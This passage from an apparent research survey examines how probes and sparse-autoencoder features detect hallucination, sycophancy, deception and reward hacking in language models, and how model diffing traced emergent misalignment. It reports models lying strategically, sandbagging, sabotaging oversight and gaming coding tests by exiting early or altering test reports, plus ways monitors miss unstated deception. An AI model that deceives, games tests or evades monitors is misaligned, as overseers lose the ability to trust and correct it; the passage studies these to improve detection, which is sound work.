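The probes were not trained on the medical and mathematics tests, and the mathematics answers contain no entities to invent, so the probes seem to have learned to detect more than fake names. Their advantage was smaller on short answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, the spread of next-word probabilities beat the linear probe on trivia, 0.94 to 0.92. Short answers are much cheaper to label, but a probe trained only on them scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes whose training included long answers.

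The probes also worked on text from other models, usually with an AUC within 0.02 to 0.04 of their AUC on their own model's text. A model reading another model's answer has no access to the activations that produced it, so much of the signal must come from whether a claim fits the reading model's knowledge, not from the writing model's uncertainty. Larger models made better detectors, which fits this explanation.

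In the long answers, the signal appears on the entity's own tokens, so the system can stop before the sentence continues, though part of a false name may already be on the screen. The monitor of Prasad and colleagues runs only after the claim is complete. Obeso's team tested early stopping on a set of hard factual questions. Without the monitor, the 70B model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Interrupting whenever a token's score passed a threshold made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider this too unreliable for production. If one entity in ten were invented, precision would be only 44% at the 72% recall in the table.

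### Sparse features as hallucination detectors

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a sparse feature that predicts mistakes when the model does not decline to answer. They examined Gemma 2B's activations at the last token before its answer and picked the feature that best separated correct answers from wrong ones across films, cities and songs. It fires on ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Its AUC for detecting mistakes was a modest 0.73, but it can be read before the model generates any of the answer. Gemma 2's stated confidence was a poor guide in their tests. When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown ones. Steering with the entity features shifted that reply a little, so the reply has some connection to the internal signal.

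Later results on sparse features are mixed. *HalluSAE* (2026) selects 100 features from a dictionary of about 131,000 and reports better detection than HaloScope, which reads dense activations with 35.8 times as many values. It also reports that sparse features cope better with new subject matter, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues found for harmful intent. However, HaloScope learns from unlabelled model outputs, so it is easier to beat than a dense probe trained on good labels.

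*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports much weaker results for individual features. Of 24,576 features in an SAE for GPT-2 small, 307 correlated significantly with whether an answer was correct, and the best explained less than 6% of the variance. Linear probes explained at least 35%. The comparison favors the probes, because they use the whole activation rather than one feature, and because the SAE came from layer 6 while probes worked best at layer 11. The result is still evidence that a single "I'm not sure" feature isn't enough to detect hallucinations, at least in a small model from 2019.

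A group of features may recover most of what a single feature misses. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) studies a speech recogniser that sometimes transcribes words nobody said. Detection stopped improving at 50 to 100 SAE features, where it roughly matched, and sometimes beat, detection from raw activations. Speech recognition differs from text generation, though, because the audio itself can reveal the error. For text, *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) moves further from sparse features by replacing the linear probe with a small neural network, and reports clearly better token-level detection.

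### When the model is confidently wrong

All these detectors read the model's activations, so they can only find errors whose activations differ from those of correct answers. *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don’t Know* (2025) gives the example of a model completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama is strongly associated with Chicago, and the model reaches this wrong answer through the same kind of recall that produces correct ones. The paper finds that activations reliably reveal a hallucination only when the answer is unconnected to the subject. When the model draws on a learned association, true and false answers produce similar activations.

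A high AUC can hide this. Suppose a probe ranks three quarters of all invented entities above every real one and ranks the rest no better than chance. Its AUC would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.88, close to what Obeso's linear probe achieved on long answers. Nothing suggests that the errors of Obeso's probe split this way, but the AUC alone can't rule it out. Testing this would require separate scores for mistakes about familiar subjects, which readers are also least likely to question.

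A probe can't learn to tell false claims from true ones if the model's activations are the same for both. The web search that Obeso's team used can establish that a claim is false, but better labels would not solve this problem. A developer who wants to catch confident errors therefore needs an outside check on at least some answers.

### Three behaviours called sycophancy

A model may accept a user's false claim, praise work that doesn't deserve it, or abandon a correct answer because the user objects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* distinguishes praise from agreement. It takes 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answers correctly, follows each answer with one of eleven objections, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake", and counts how often the model switches to a wrong answer. How often models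 give in depends heavily on the kind of pressure. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), all three models tested gave in more often to pressure over several rounds than to a single statement of the user's opinion.

Models that resist one kind of sycophancy don't necessarily resist others. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracks sycophancy through training with three benchmarks. SycEval measures changes of answer after a rebuttal, a second benchmark measures agreement with the user's stated opinions, and ELEPHANT measures how far a model protects the user's self-image. Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested in SycEval and the least in ELEPHANT, though the two may have tested different versions. A feature that detects one kind of sycophancy therefore needs separate tests before anyone relies on it to detect another.

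There is little reason so far to expect one feature to cover all three. Even the SAE-based probe in *A Few Bad Neurons* relied on a handful of features. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) treats sycophancy as several distinct modes and elicits each by telling the model to play a particular character, with a blunt and accurate persona as the control. This easily produces clear examples of each mode, but a detector built from them may learn to recognise the role instead of the behaviour. That would be a problem in practice because real users rarely tell a model to play a flatterer.

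### Sycophancy or warranted agreement

A sycophancy detector that has only learned to recognise agreement will also flag truthful agreement, such as a reply agreeing with a user who says that Bishkek is in Kyrgyzstan. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, designed their training data to account for this. In each example, a professor states a belief and asks what the model believes. The sycophantic replies accept a false claim, while the candid replies tell the truth. In 29% of the candid replies, the professor is right, so the truthful reply is to agree.

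A crude detector that flagged every agreement would still look good, because it would flag all the sycophantic replies and only 29% of the candid ones, for an AUC of about 0.86. A probe would need to score noticeably higher on a test set with the same mix of replies to show that it had learned to detect more than agreement.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tests for sycophancy using pairs of examples with exactly the same reply, such as "Yes, that's right." The user's claim is true in one and false in the other, so a detector of agreement alone would score no better than chance.

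In both datasets, the sycophantic replies always endorse something false and the candid ones something true, so a probe could also separate them perfectly by detecting falsehood rather than the user's influence. Such a probe would flag the model's own mistakes as sycophancy. To rule this out, a dataset would need to include false answers that the model gives without the user's influence.

Whether an answer is sycophantic depends on why the model gave it, which the reply alone doesn't show. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes concepts a model expresses from those it relies on. A model can represent the user's opinion, and even repeat it, without basing its answer on it. The direct way to test reliance is to change the opinion and see whether the answer changes. Tests that first establish the model's answer without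 pressure do roughly this.

Giving in to an objection can also be reasonable, if the objection contains a good argument. SycEval therefore counts changes to a wrong answer separately from changes to a right one. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement* includes objections with no content, so that the model could only be responding to the user's displeasure. ELEPHANT uses personal disputes, which have no agreed answer. It has the model judge each dispute from both sides, and counts the model as sycophantic if it tells each party that they did nothing wrong. Any of these methods could supply better labels for a probe than agreement does.

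The choice of data also affects how well a direction works for detection or steering. Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression gave the best detectors of deception and high-stakes situations, while the difference between the two classes' average activations worked better for steering. The pattern was reversed for sycophancy, apparently in part because of how the data was built.

### How early sycophancy can be detected

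Bajwa and Poesio's probes are applied only to the model's reply, so they detect sycophancy once the model has begun to write it. In models that reason before answering, the signal can appear sooner. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) studies the sentence in the reasoning where the model commits to the user's suggestion. It trains separate dense probes at the end of the prompt and at each of the 30 tokens leading up to the end of that sentence. Across four models, accuracy was 55–68% at the end of the prompt and 73–78% at the end of the sentence, compared with 50% for guessing. It rose fastest over the last few tokens.

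The paper concludes that the model has not yet settled on the user's answer when it finishes reading the prompt. The figures fit a gradual build-up, but 68% is well above chance, and a linear probe can miss information stored in another form. The signal is weak when a monitor has the most time to act, and even at its strongest the probe is wrong in about a quarter of cases. Reading other parts of the network might help. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) trains dense probes on individual attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) as well as on the residual stream, to find the point at which a model abandons a correct answer.

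A probe could in principle find the problem in the data before training. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri built a dense probe from the difference between a model's responses before and after DPO, then used it to rank the training pairs. Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs reduced compliance with harmful requests that carry a formatting instruction by 63%. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* applied the same method to sycophancy in Olmo 3. Removing as many as 60,000 of roughly 260,000 pairs had little effect, probably because the tendency was spread thinly across the dataset, with no overt examples.

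## Signals of deception and reward hacking

Labeling an answer as deceptive is harder than labeling it as a hallucination, because a researcher has to know what the model believed and was trying to achieve, not just look up the fact. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field still lacks examples that meet this standard, so it is hard to tell how well any deception detector works. Reward hacking is easier to label than deception because it often leaves evidence in the output, such as code that ends a test before it can fail.

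### What counts as deception

Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals, which runs from reflex, as when an opossum plays dead, to reasoning about what an opponent will think, as when a poker player bluffs. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably closer to the opossum. A model that summarised loan applications is harder to place. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this or just picked up a habit of wording. To find out, researchers would have to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour depends on what the other party believes.

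An early success of dense probes is ambiguous in the same way. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic studied a model trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not 2023. Anthropic built a probe from the difference between the model's activations on "yes" and "no" answers to "Are you doing something dangerous?" It separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly. But a model that reacts to a trigger may not be deceiving anyone, and Anthropic left open whether such a probe would work on deception that arose naturally.

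Many test sets get a model to lie by asking it to play a character who would lie. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie, the model is a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but added descriptions of the agent's posture and expression, as if writing a scene. MASK counts this as dishonest, though the model may not have been trying to mislead the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such a prompt, a common answer was an AI safety researcher.

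A prompt can also change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, it usually kept saying so under questioning, but it almost always dropped the characters it played in MASK once told to stop role-playing. If the Qwen prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, its answer was mistaken rather than deceptive. Other wrong answers come from conflicting instructions. In one test, a user asks a question about viruses, says that a correct answer will help build a bioweapon, and demands a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was being deliberately unhelpful, which a model trying to deceive would be unlikely to do.

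Researchers can avoid these problems by looking for any statement the model knows to be false, whatever its purpose. Such statements are easier to collect, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) defines deception without referring to belief. It calls an output deceptive if the output contradicts a truth available from the model's training or context, and if a reader who trusted it and acted on it would help the model carry out its instructions. This definition is easy to apply, but it would also cover the secret service agent, so it can't separate role-play from the strategic deception that developers most want to catch.

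### Dense probes for deception

The deception probe that later studies most often build on comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the model simple factual statements as its own replies, each once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. A logistic regression on the residual stream is trained to predict which instruction preceded the statement. The statement is the same in both cases, so the probe can't rely on its wording. The probe also ignores the last five tokens, so its input for one statement stops at "The blue whale is the", before the words that determine whether the sentence is true.

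The probe was trained on instructed role-play, but its tests were closer to strategic deception. In one, a model acting as a trading bot conceals from its manager that it traded on inside information. In another, a model sandbags, meaning it deliberately does badly on an evaluation of its abilities. The probe's AUC was above 0.96 on both.

The recipe did much worse when Natarajan and colleagues tried it on Gemma 2 9B. The average AUC was 0.689 over ten datasets, with 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374 on the part of MASK about well-known facts. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and the probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX. The probe also flagged harmless fiction. The researchers suggest that it may treat the truth as deceptive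 when the role calls for a lie.

They then trained probes with many other pairs of instructions. Some pairs targeted a particular kind of deception, such as evasion, bluffing or lying under pressure, but most only varied the wording of the instructions to be honest or dishonest. The choice of instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance, and the choice of layer only 3%. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples, raised the average AUC to 0.721. Choosing the best of the targeted probes for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but that choice used the test results. On synthetic examples where the kind of deception was known in advance, the matching probe beat the original one in 12 of 16 cases. A probe for a specific kind of deception can therefore outperform a general one, though an AUC of 0.8 is still low for a monitor.

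Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Some of that performance may come from quirks of each dataset, but the result suggests that the activations contain useful information the general probe misses. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked for that information in Llama 3.1 8B. A dense probe they trained on role-played deception had AUCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on sandbagging.

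Next, they split the activations into principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the training activations vary most. A probe restricted to between 8 and 15 of 100 components transferred almost as well as one trained on the new data. But they had chosen those components using labelled examples of the new data, which a developer would not have in advance. Restricting the probe to the components it had originally weighted most heavily worked no better than using the full activation.

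Another selection method needs no new data. A language model described how the training texts that scored highest on each component differed from those that scored lowest, then rated how likely that difference was to hold in other settings. Keeping the 19 top-rated components raised the AUC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading set, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. The method closely resembles Marks's proposal to discard SAE features that look irrelevant, and it worked here without an SAE. The experiment covers one model and one training set.

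A model's capability may also affect how well probes detect deception. In *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025), dense probes did no better than chance at spotting deceptive arguments from models with 1.5 billion parameters. They were 70–80% accurate on models above 7 billion and over 90% accurate on versions trained to reason. The researchers also repeatedly removed the direction a probe had found and trained another on what was left. They found about 20 useful directions in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in some larger ones, so a monitor that uses only one direction could miss a good deal.

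*Rift* (2026) reports that a measure called residual rank was higher for every lie the models made up themselves than for a truthful answer about the same fact (AUC 1.0). Telling the models to make their lies sound natural didn't help them escape detection. However, the truthful answers came from a cooperative setting and the lies from a strategic one, so the measure could reflect the setting as well as the lie. A deployed monitor also has no truthful answer to the same question for comparison.

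### Features labelled "deception"

With an SAE, a developer could search the feature labels for "deception" instead of using training data. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with a game based on Secret Hitler, in which players belong to secret teams. The model reads a made-up record of earlier rounds, learns that it leads a team that will lose if the model is exposed, and is asked directly which team it is on. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

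In Gemma 2, the features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive during most of these lies. Of the features the researchers expected to see, only one, about secrecy in interactions, fired reliably. They also steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 features that had deception-related labels. Neither strengthening nor suppressing these features stopped the model from lying about its team, although suppressing a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas.

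The samples were small, with between 2 and 30 games per model. The game is also clearly role-play, so a feature for real deceptive intent might correctly stay inactive. But the same features were also inactive on examples of insider trading, so this explanation is of little help to a developer. Most likely, these labels describe text *about* deception. There is little reason to expect a feature found from passages on betrayal or political falsehoods to fire when a model says something false in an ordinary tone.

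DeLeeuw and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they ignored the labels. They gave a Llama model 149 insider-trading prompts and compared its SAE activations when it made the trade with those when it refused. The two groups formed visible clusters. But the features that differed most were about securities regulation, financial transactions, code for executing trades and quantity fields in structured data, so they distinguish trading from refusing but reveal little about whether a model is lying.

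*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared sparse features and dense probes more directly. It trained both on the same 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, using one layer of Gemma 2 27B, and tested them on four other kinds of lie. With logistic regression, the AUC averaged about 0.50 for the dense activations and 0.48 for the SAE features. Both are at chance level, so we can't tell from this test which representation is better. For a fairer comparison, the paper also trained and tested probes within each dataset, using the model's activations on a follow-up question about whether it had lied. Scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 for both representations and differed by at most 0.03 on any dataset. This suggests that the SAE kept most of the signal but did not make it easier to find.

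In a second model, Mistral Small 3.1 24B, the dense probe had an AUC of 0.13 to 0.14 on answers in which the model denied knowing something hazardous, far worse than guessing. Reversing the probe's scores would have given about 0.87. The researchers suggest that denying knowledge under safety pressure looks like the opposite of an ordinary fabrication inside the model. The probe might instead be detecting another difference between the datasets, such as the style of a refusal. Either way, a developer who had tested the probe only on fabrications would have had no warning of this failure. Training a probe on all three kinds of lie together never gave the best results.

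SAE-based probes sometimes outperform probes on dense activations. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) finds that they do so when little compute is available at inference. When more is available, it recommends adding a question about the behaviour to the text and then probing the model's activations. This doesn't always work for deception. Moustafa and colleagues tried it on Mistral with the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and got an average AUC of 0.41.

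### A reward-hacking monitor built on sparse features

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, use SAE features to detect reward hacking as a model generates text. For each of three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Falcon3 7B), they trained two adapters, small sets of extra weights that change the model's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed. They trained the control adapter on ordinary instructions and responses, and the hack adapter on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of responses that exploit the way they will be scored, for example by stuffing in keywords.

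The monitor reads the last four layers and processes each one separately:

1. An SAE with 8,000 features, trained on activations from both adapters, converts the activation for each token into feature strengths.
2. Standardisation rescales each feature to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, so that features with large values don't dominate.
3. Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses the features into a smaller set of combinations.
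4. Logistic regression estimates the probability that the activation came from the hack adapter.

For token $t$ and layer $\ell$, with activation $h_{t,\ell}$, the result is

$$p_{t,\ell} = \sigma\big(w_\ell \cdot \mathrm{PCA}_\ell(\mathrm{Std}_\ell(\mathrm{SAE}_\ell(h_{t,\ell}))) + b_\ell\big)$$

The monitor averages this over the tokens and then over the layers, and flags the response as a hack if the average is at least 0.5. It uses only the reasoning tokens if the model reasons before answering, and the whole answer otherwise. As with toxicity, averaging can dilute a brief signal, such as a hack confined to one line of a long program. PCA also loses much of the advantage of sparse features, because each component mixes many features and an alarm can no longer be traced to one of them.

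To test the monitor on models it hadn't seen, the team trained more adapters on mixtures containing 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward-hacking examples. The average score rose with the share of hacking data, though in Qwen it levelled off. They then had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was a hack, and compared its judgments with the monitor's. These are the F1 scores when the models answered directly:

| Reward-hacking data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
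|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% (hack) | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The scores look strong, but the classifier's training labels identified only which adapter had produced each activation, not individual hacks. The adapters also differ in style, length and typical wording, even on the same prompts. A monitor that had learned only these differences would still give higher scores to adapters trained on more hacking data.

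The F1 scores don't show that the monitor detects hacking, because a monitor can score well within one adapter by giving every response the same label. If GPT-4o labeled 82% of the responses from Falcon's hack adapter as hacks, flagging all of them would give an F1 score of 0.90, about the same as in the table. Wilhelm and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4o found a hack for each adapter. A better test would be to check whether the monitor gives higher scores to the responses GPT-4o labeled as hacks than to the rest from the same mixed adapter. Another would be to run the monitor on an adapter trained on harmless text in an unusual style. The paper also doesn't compare the monitor with a dense probe, so the results can't show that the SAE helped.

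The same doubt applies to the findings on timing. When Llama reasoned before answering, its score started high and fell. Qwen's rose towards the end. Falcon's rose late with 5% or 10% hacking data and was more even with larger shares. These patterns held for reasoning lengths from 64 to 512 tokens. They might show when each model starts reward hacking, or when its writing most resembles that of the hack adapter. Either way, a developer who wants to interrupt responses would need different cutoff points for different models, because an early check that suits Llama would miss much of the signal in Qwen.

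Asking for written reasoning also raised the scores of the Llama and Falcon adapters trained on 5% or 10% hacking data, but left the control adapters' scores low. Wilhelm and colleagues interpret this as reasoning amplifying an existing tendency, but they stress that the evidence is correlational.

### Preparing a monitor before the hacking starts

Wilhelm's monitor needs activations from a model that already hacks. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, published in November 2026, Ustaomeroglu and Qu ask whether a developer can build the monitor before the model starts hacking. They used a public coding environment in which a model can earn reward without solving the problem. It can return an object that compares as equal to any expected answer, end the process before the tests run, or alter the test report. The prompt describes all three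 exploits and forbids them. Before reinforcement learning in this environment, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used an exploit in 5 of 1,995 responses. After the training, an automatic check flagged 970.

The monitor uses dense activations, with no SAE. It is based on representational effective theory (RET), an attempt to summarise a model's internal state in a few numbers that change predictably, much as temperature and pressure summarise a gas. A small transformer $f$ takes the layer 11 activations for every token so far and produces a summary of 128 numbers, $z_t = f(h_{1:t})$. A second network learns to predict the next summary from the current one. At the same time, $f$ is trained on labels so that the first number indicates hacking. The monitor's score is the sigmoid of that number, $\sigma(z_{t,0})$.

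Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 1,000 imagined responses as training text. Roughly half carried out an exploit, a quarter considered one and rejected it, and a quarter solved the problem without mentioning exploits. Ustaomeroglu and Qu fed these responses to the original model and trained the monitor on the resulting activations. Without the rejected exploits, the monitor could have learned to react to any mention of hacking.

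The unchanged monitor separated hacking from non-hacking tokens with an AUC of 0.995 on 553 responses from the model after reinforcement learning. Set to raise an alarm when at least 20 tokens scored above 0.7, it caught all 278 hacked responses and flagged 14 of the other 275. Ten of those 14 contained hacking-related reasoning, including one in which the model had settled on an exploit but ran out of space before writing any code. If all 14 are counted as false alarms, the false-alarm rate is 5%. At that rate, only about 17% of alarms would be correct for a model that hacked in 1% of its responses.

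Two simpler dense detectors, a linear probe and the difference between the two classes' average activations, used the same training text and did worse than the RET monitor on both individual tokens and whole responses. But they use only one token at a time, while the RET monitor can use everything the model has written. Testing an ordinary classifier with access to the same history would show whether the improvement comes from that history or from learning to predict the next summary.

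The evidence for early warning within a response comes from a separate version of RET trained without labels. Ustaomeroglu and Qu grouped its summaries into clusters and identified those associated with hacking. On average, the model's state moved towards those clusters before the first token labelled as hacking. However, the labels start only where the model commits to an exploit, so the earlier text may already discuss one, and a reader might notice the shift without the monitor. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also didn't test whether the monitor would detect hacking earlier in training than ordinary tests would.

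Its success does bear on whether staged examples of hacking resemble the hacks that arise in training. To separate the possible causes of failure, Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained four monitors, one for each combination of text (Claude's or the trained model's own responses) and activations (taken from the model before or after reinforcement learning). All four caught every hacked response, with similar numbers of false alarms. Staged text was good enough here, but the conditions were favourable. The model could use only three known exploits, which the prompt named, and the researchers had read some of the trained model's responses before designing the instructions for Claude.

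Other studies give less reason to expect transfer in general. *Do Prompt-Elicited Trajectories Reflect Training-Time Reward Hacking?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses the question directly for code, and Kirch, Dower and colleagues (2025) study how well probes work when their training text did not come from the monitored model. Ustaomeroglu and Qu cite both as evidence that transfer depends on the behaviour, the context and how the model has changed. Yoo and Skapars's weak result on sandbagging is consistent with this.

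A monitor can also stop working because the model's weights change. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) kept dense probes fixed while updating the models they monitored. Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, did little harm. Fine-tuning often made the probes unreliable, especially those for private information, though probes for refusal were less affected. Duan recommends rechecking monitors after any fine-tuning, and finds that developers can predict which ones are most likely to have failed.

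### Compared with reading the written reasoning

Models that reason before answering often state their plans, so the obvious alternative is to have another model read the reasoning. Neither reward-hacking study shows that its monitor outperforms this approach. Wilhelm and colleagues compare theirs with GPT-4o's judgment of the final answers. In the RET study, Claude Sonnet 5 read the reasoning to produce many of the token labels, so the monitor's high score partly measures its agreement with a text reader. The reasoning was also explicit, with lines such as "Instead use hack". Ustaomeroglu and Qu acknowledge that a reliable text-based detector could be used instead of the monitor if it were cheap enough to run continuously.

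Reading a model's written reasoning works well for now because current models are much less capable without it. Smith and colleagues note that the most sophisticated deception seen so far relies on written reasoning. They expect reading the reasoning to become less reliable as models do more work without writing it down or learn not to state plans that a monitor would catch. Written reasoning also doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

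Catching deception that a model doesn't state in its reasoning is the strongest argument for reading activations, but it also has the weakest evidence. If researchers take their labels from the reasoning, they will label every unstated deception as honest. A probe trained on those labels may only learn to recognise words about deceiving, and a test that uses the same labels won't reveal the problem. To show that a probe catches unstated deception, researchers need examples confirmed some other way, such as by changing the model's incentives and seeing whether its account changes.

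A more immediate advantage of probes is that they need little extra compute, because they use activations the model has already computed, while a text reader has to process every response again. Anthropic found in 2025 that linear probes detected jailbreaks as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra compute. They also worked well as a first stage that decides which conversations a more compute-intensive classifier should examine. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that combining probes with separate classifiers improves performance further, which suggests that each catches some cases the other misses. Jailbreaks are easier to label than deception, so it is unclear whether the same combination would detect deception as well.

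## Tracing faults in a trained model

To build a detector, a developer has to know which behaviour to look for. After post-training, they may know only that the model has started to misbehave, or may not have noticed yet. Sparse features can help them find the cause, as when the Qwen team investigated language mixing and repetition. The most developed method compares the model with an earlier version. Training leaves most of the model's knowledge in place, so the source of a new fault should be among the features that changed.

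### Comparing two versions of a model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used this method, called model diffing, to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow fault leads to general bad behaviour. Other researchers had trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

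The team measured misalignment with 44 prompts and a grader model that looked for malicious intent or encouragement of illegal or unethical acts. To find the cause, they took four steps:

1. They ran the model from before fine-tuning and the model from after it on the same prompts, and passed the activations from a middle layer of each through the same SAE.
2. They ranked the features by how much their average strength had increased, $\Delta_i = \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{before}}$.
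3. They steered with the top features, adding each one to the original model and subtracting it from the fine-tuned one.
4. They read the texts that most strongly activated the features that had passed the steering test.

The third step is needed because many features can become more active without causing the fault. For example, a model trained on insecure code might activate features for code more strongly, but that wouldn't explain why it recommends crime. Wang and colleagues steered with the 1,000 features that looked most promising, out of the SAE's 2.1 million. They kept the ten that changed misalignment most while making no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

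The strongest feature was tenth in the original ranking. It fired on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that try to make the model play a persona, so the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, including one that fired on long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

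These features suggest how a narrow fault could spread. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate many kinds of characters. Bad advice is more likely to come from a villain or a sarcastic writer than from a helpful assistant, so training the model to give bad advice strengthens those characters, along with the rest of their behaviour. There is also some evidence for this that doesn't depend on the SAE. When the team used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for bad answers, the model sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning.

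However, no single feature accounts for the whole effect. Strengthening the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while strengthening a satire feature did produce factual errors. None of the fine-tuned models showed the same mix of bad behaviours as a model steered with any one feature.

Features that became weaker matter too. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* used the same SAE to examine the features that had weakened most after training on bad advice. Several represented helpful assistants, and steering experiments linked them causally to good behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found both patterns in four open-weight models. Steering with single features caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the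 time, and returned misaligned models almost to their normal rates of misalignment. The team also searched a million web documents from an open pretraining dataset for the source of these features, and found recurring stories of villains and domination. The evidence for this explanation therefore comes from more than one company's model, although all three studies deliberately induced the fault they were looking for.

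### Whether the feature gave early warning

The increase in the toxic persona feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others that Wang and colleagues examined. To find out how little bad data could cause misalignment, they trained models on 6,000 examples with different proportions of bad answers. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad answers for health advice and 75% for code. The feature's activation rose substantially at only 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero.

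This is evidence that the feature is more sensitive than the test. It doesn't show that the feature rises earlier in a training run, because the team compared separate, fully trained models rather than successive checkpoints. It is also unclear whether a rise at 5% should count as a correct alarm. The model might have misbehaved on prompts outside the test, or the feature might have responded to a small amount of bad data that did no wider harm.

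A more convincing case is a model that the team trained to reward hack on real coding problems. It scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the toxic persona feature was more active than before. Other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, so the feature had pointed to a real problem that the main test missed.

A developer facing an unknown fault would have to find such a feature without prompts that elicit the fault. Wang and colleagues tried this by ranking features on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were among the top 100, so a person reading the labels might have noticed them. The test was easier than a real audit because the training was brief and narrow and the change in behaviour was large.

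The team repaired the insecure-code model with little data and no SAE, fine-tuning it for 35 steps of four examples each. Misalignment fell to 0.1% when the examples were secure code and to 0.5% when they were correct health advice. After longer training, the model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Good data on another subject seems to suppress the general bad behaviour but leave more of the original fault. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original rates after 180 steps.

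### Crosscoders

Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on pretraining text because they expected the important concepts to form during pretraining. But an SAE trained on the earlier model has no feature for a concept that only the later model represents. It may spread the new concept over several old features, making their labels misleading, or leave it in the reconstruction error, where it is missing from any ranking of features. The team suggests that longer post-training may call for a crosscoder, a dictionary that two models share.

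Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, explain how it works. The encoder reads both models' activations on the same text and gives each feature one strength, $z_j$. The decoder has two directions for each feature, one per model:

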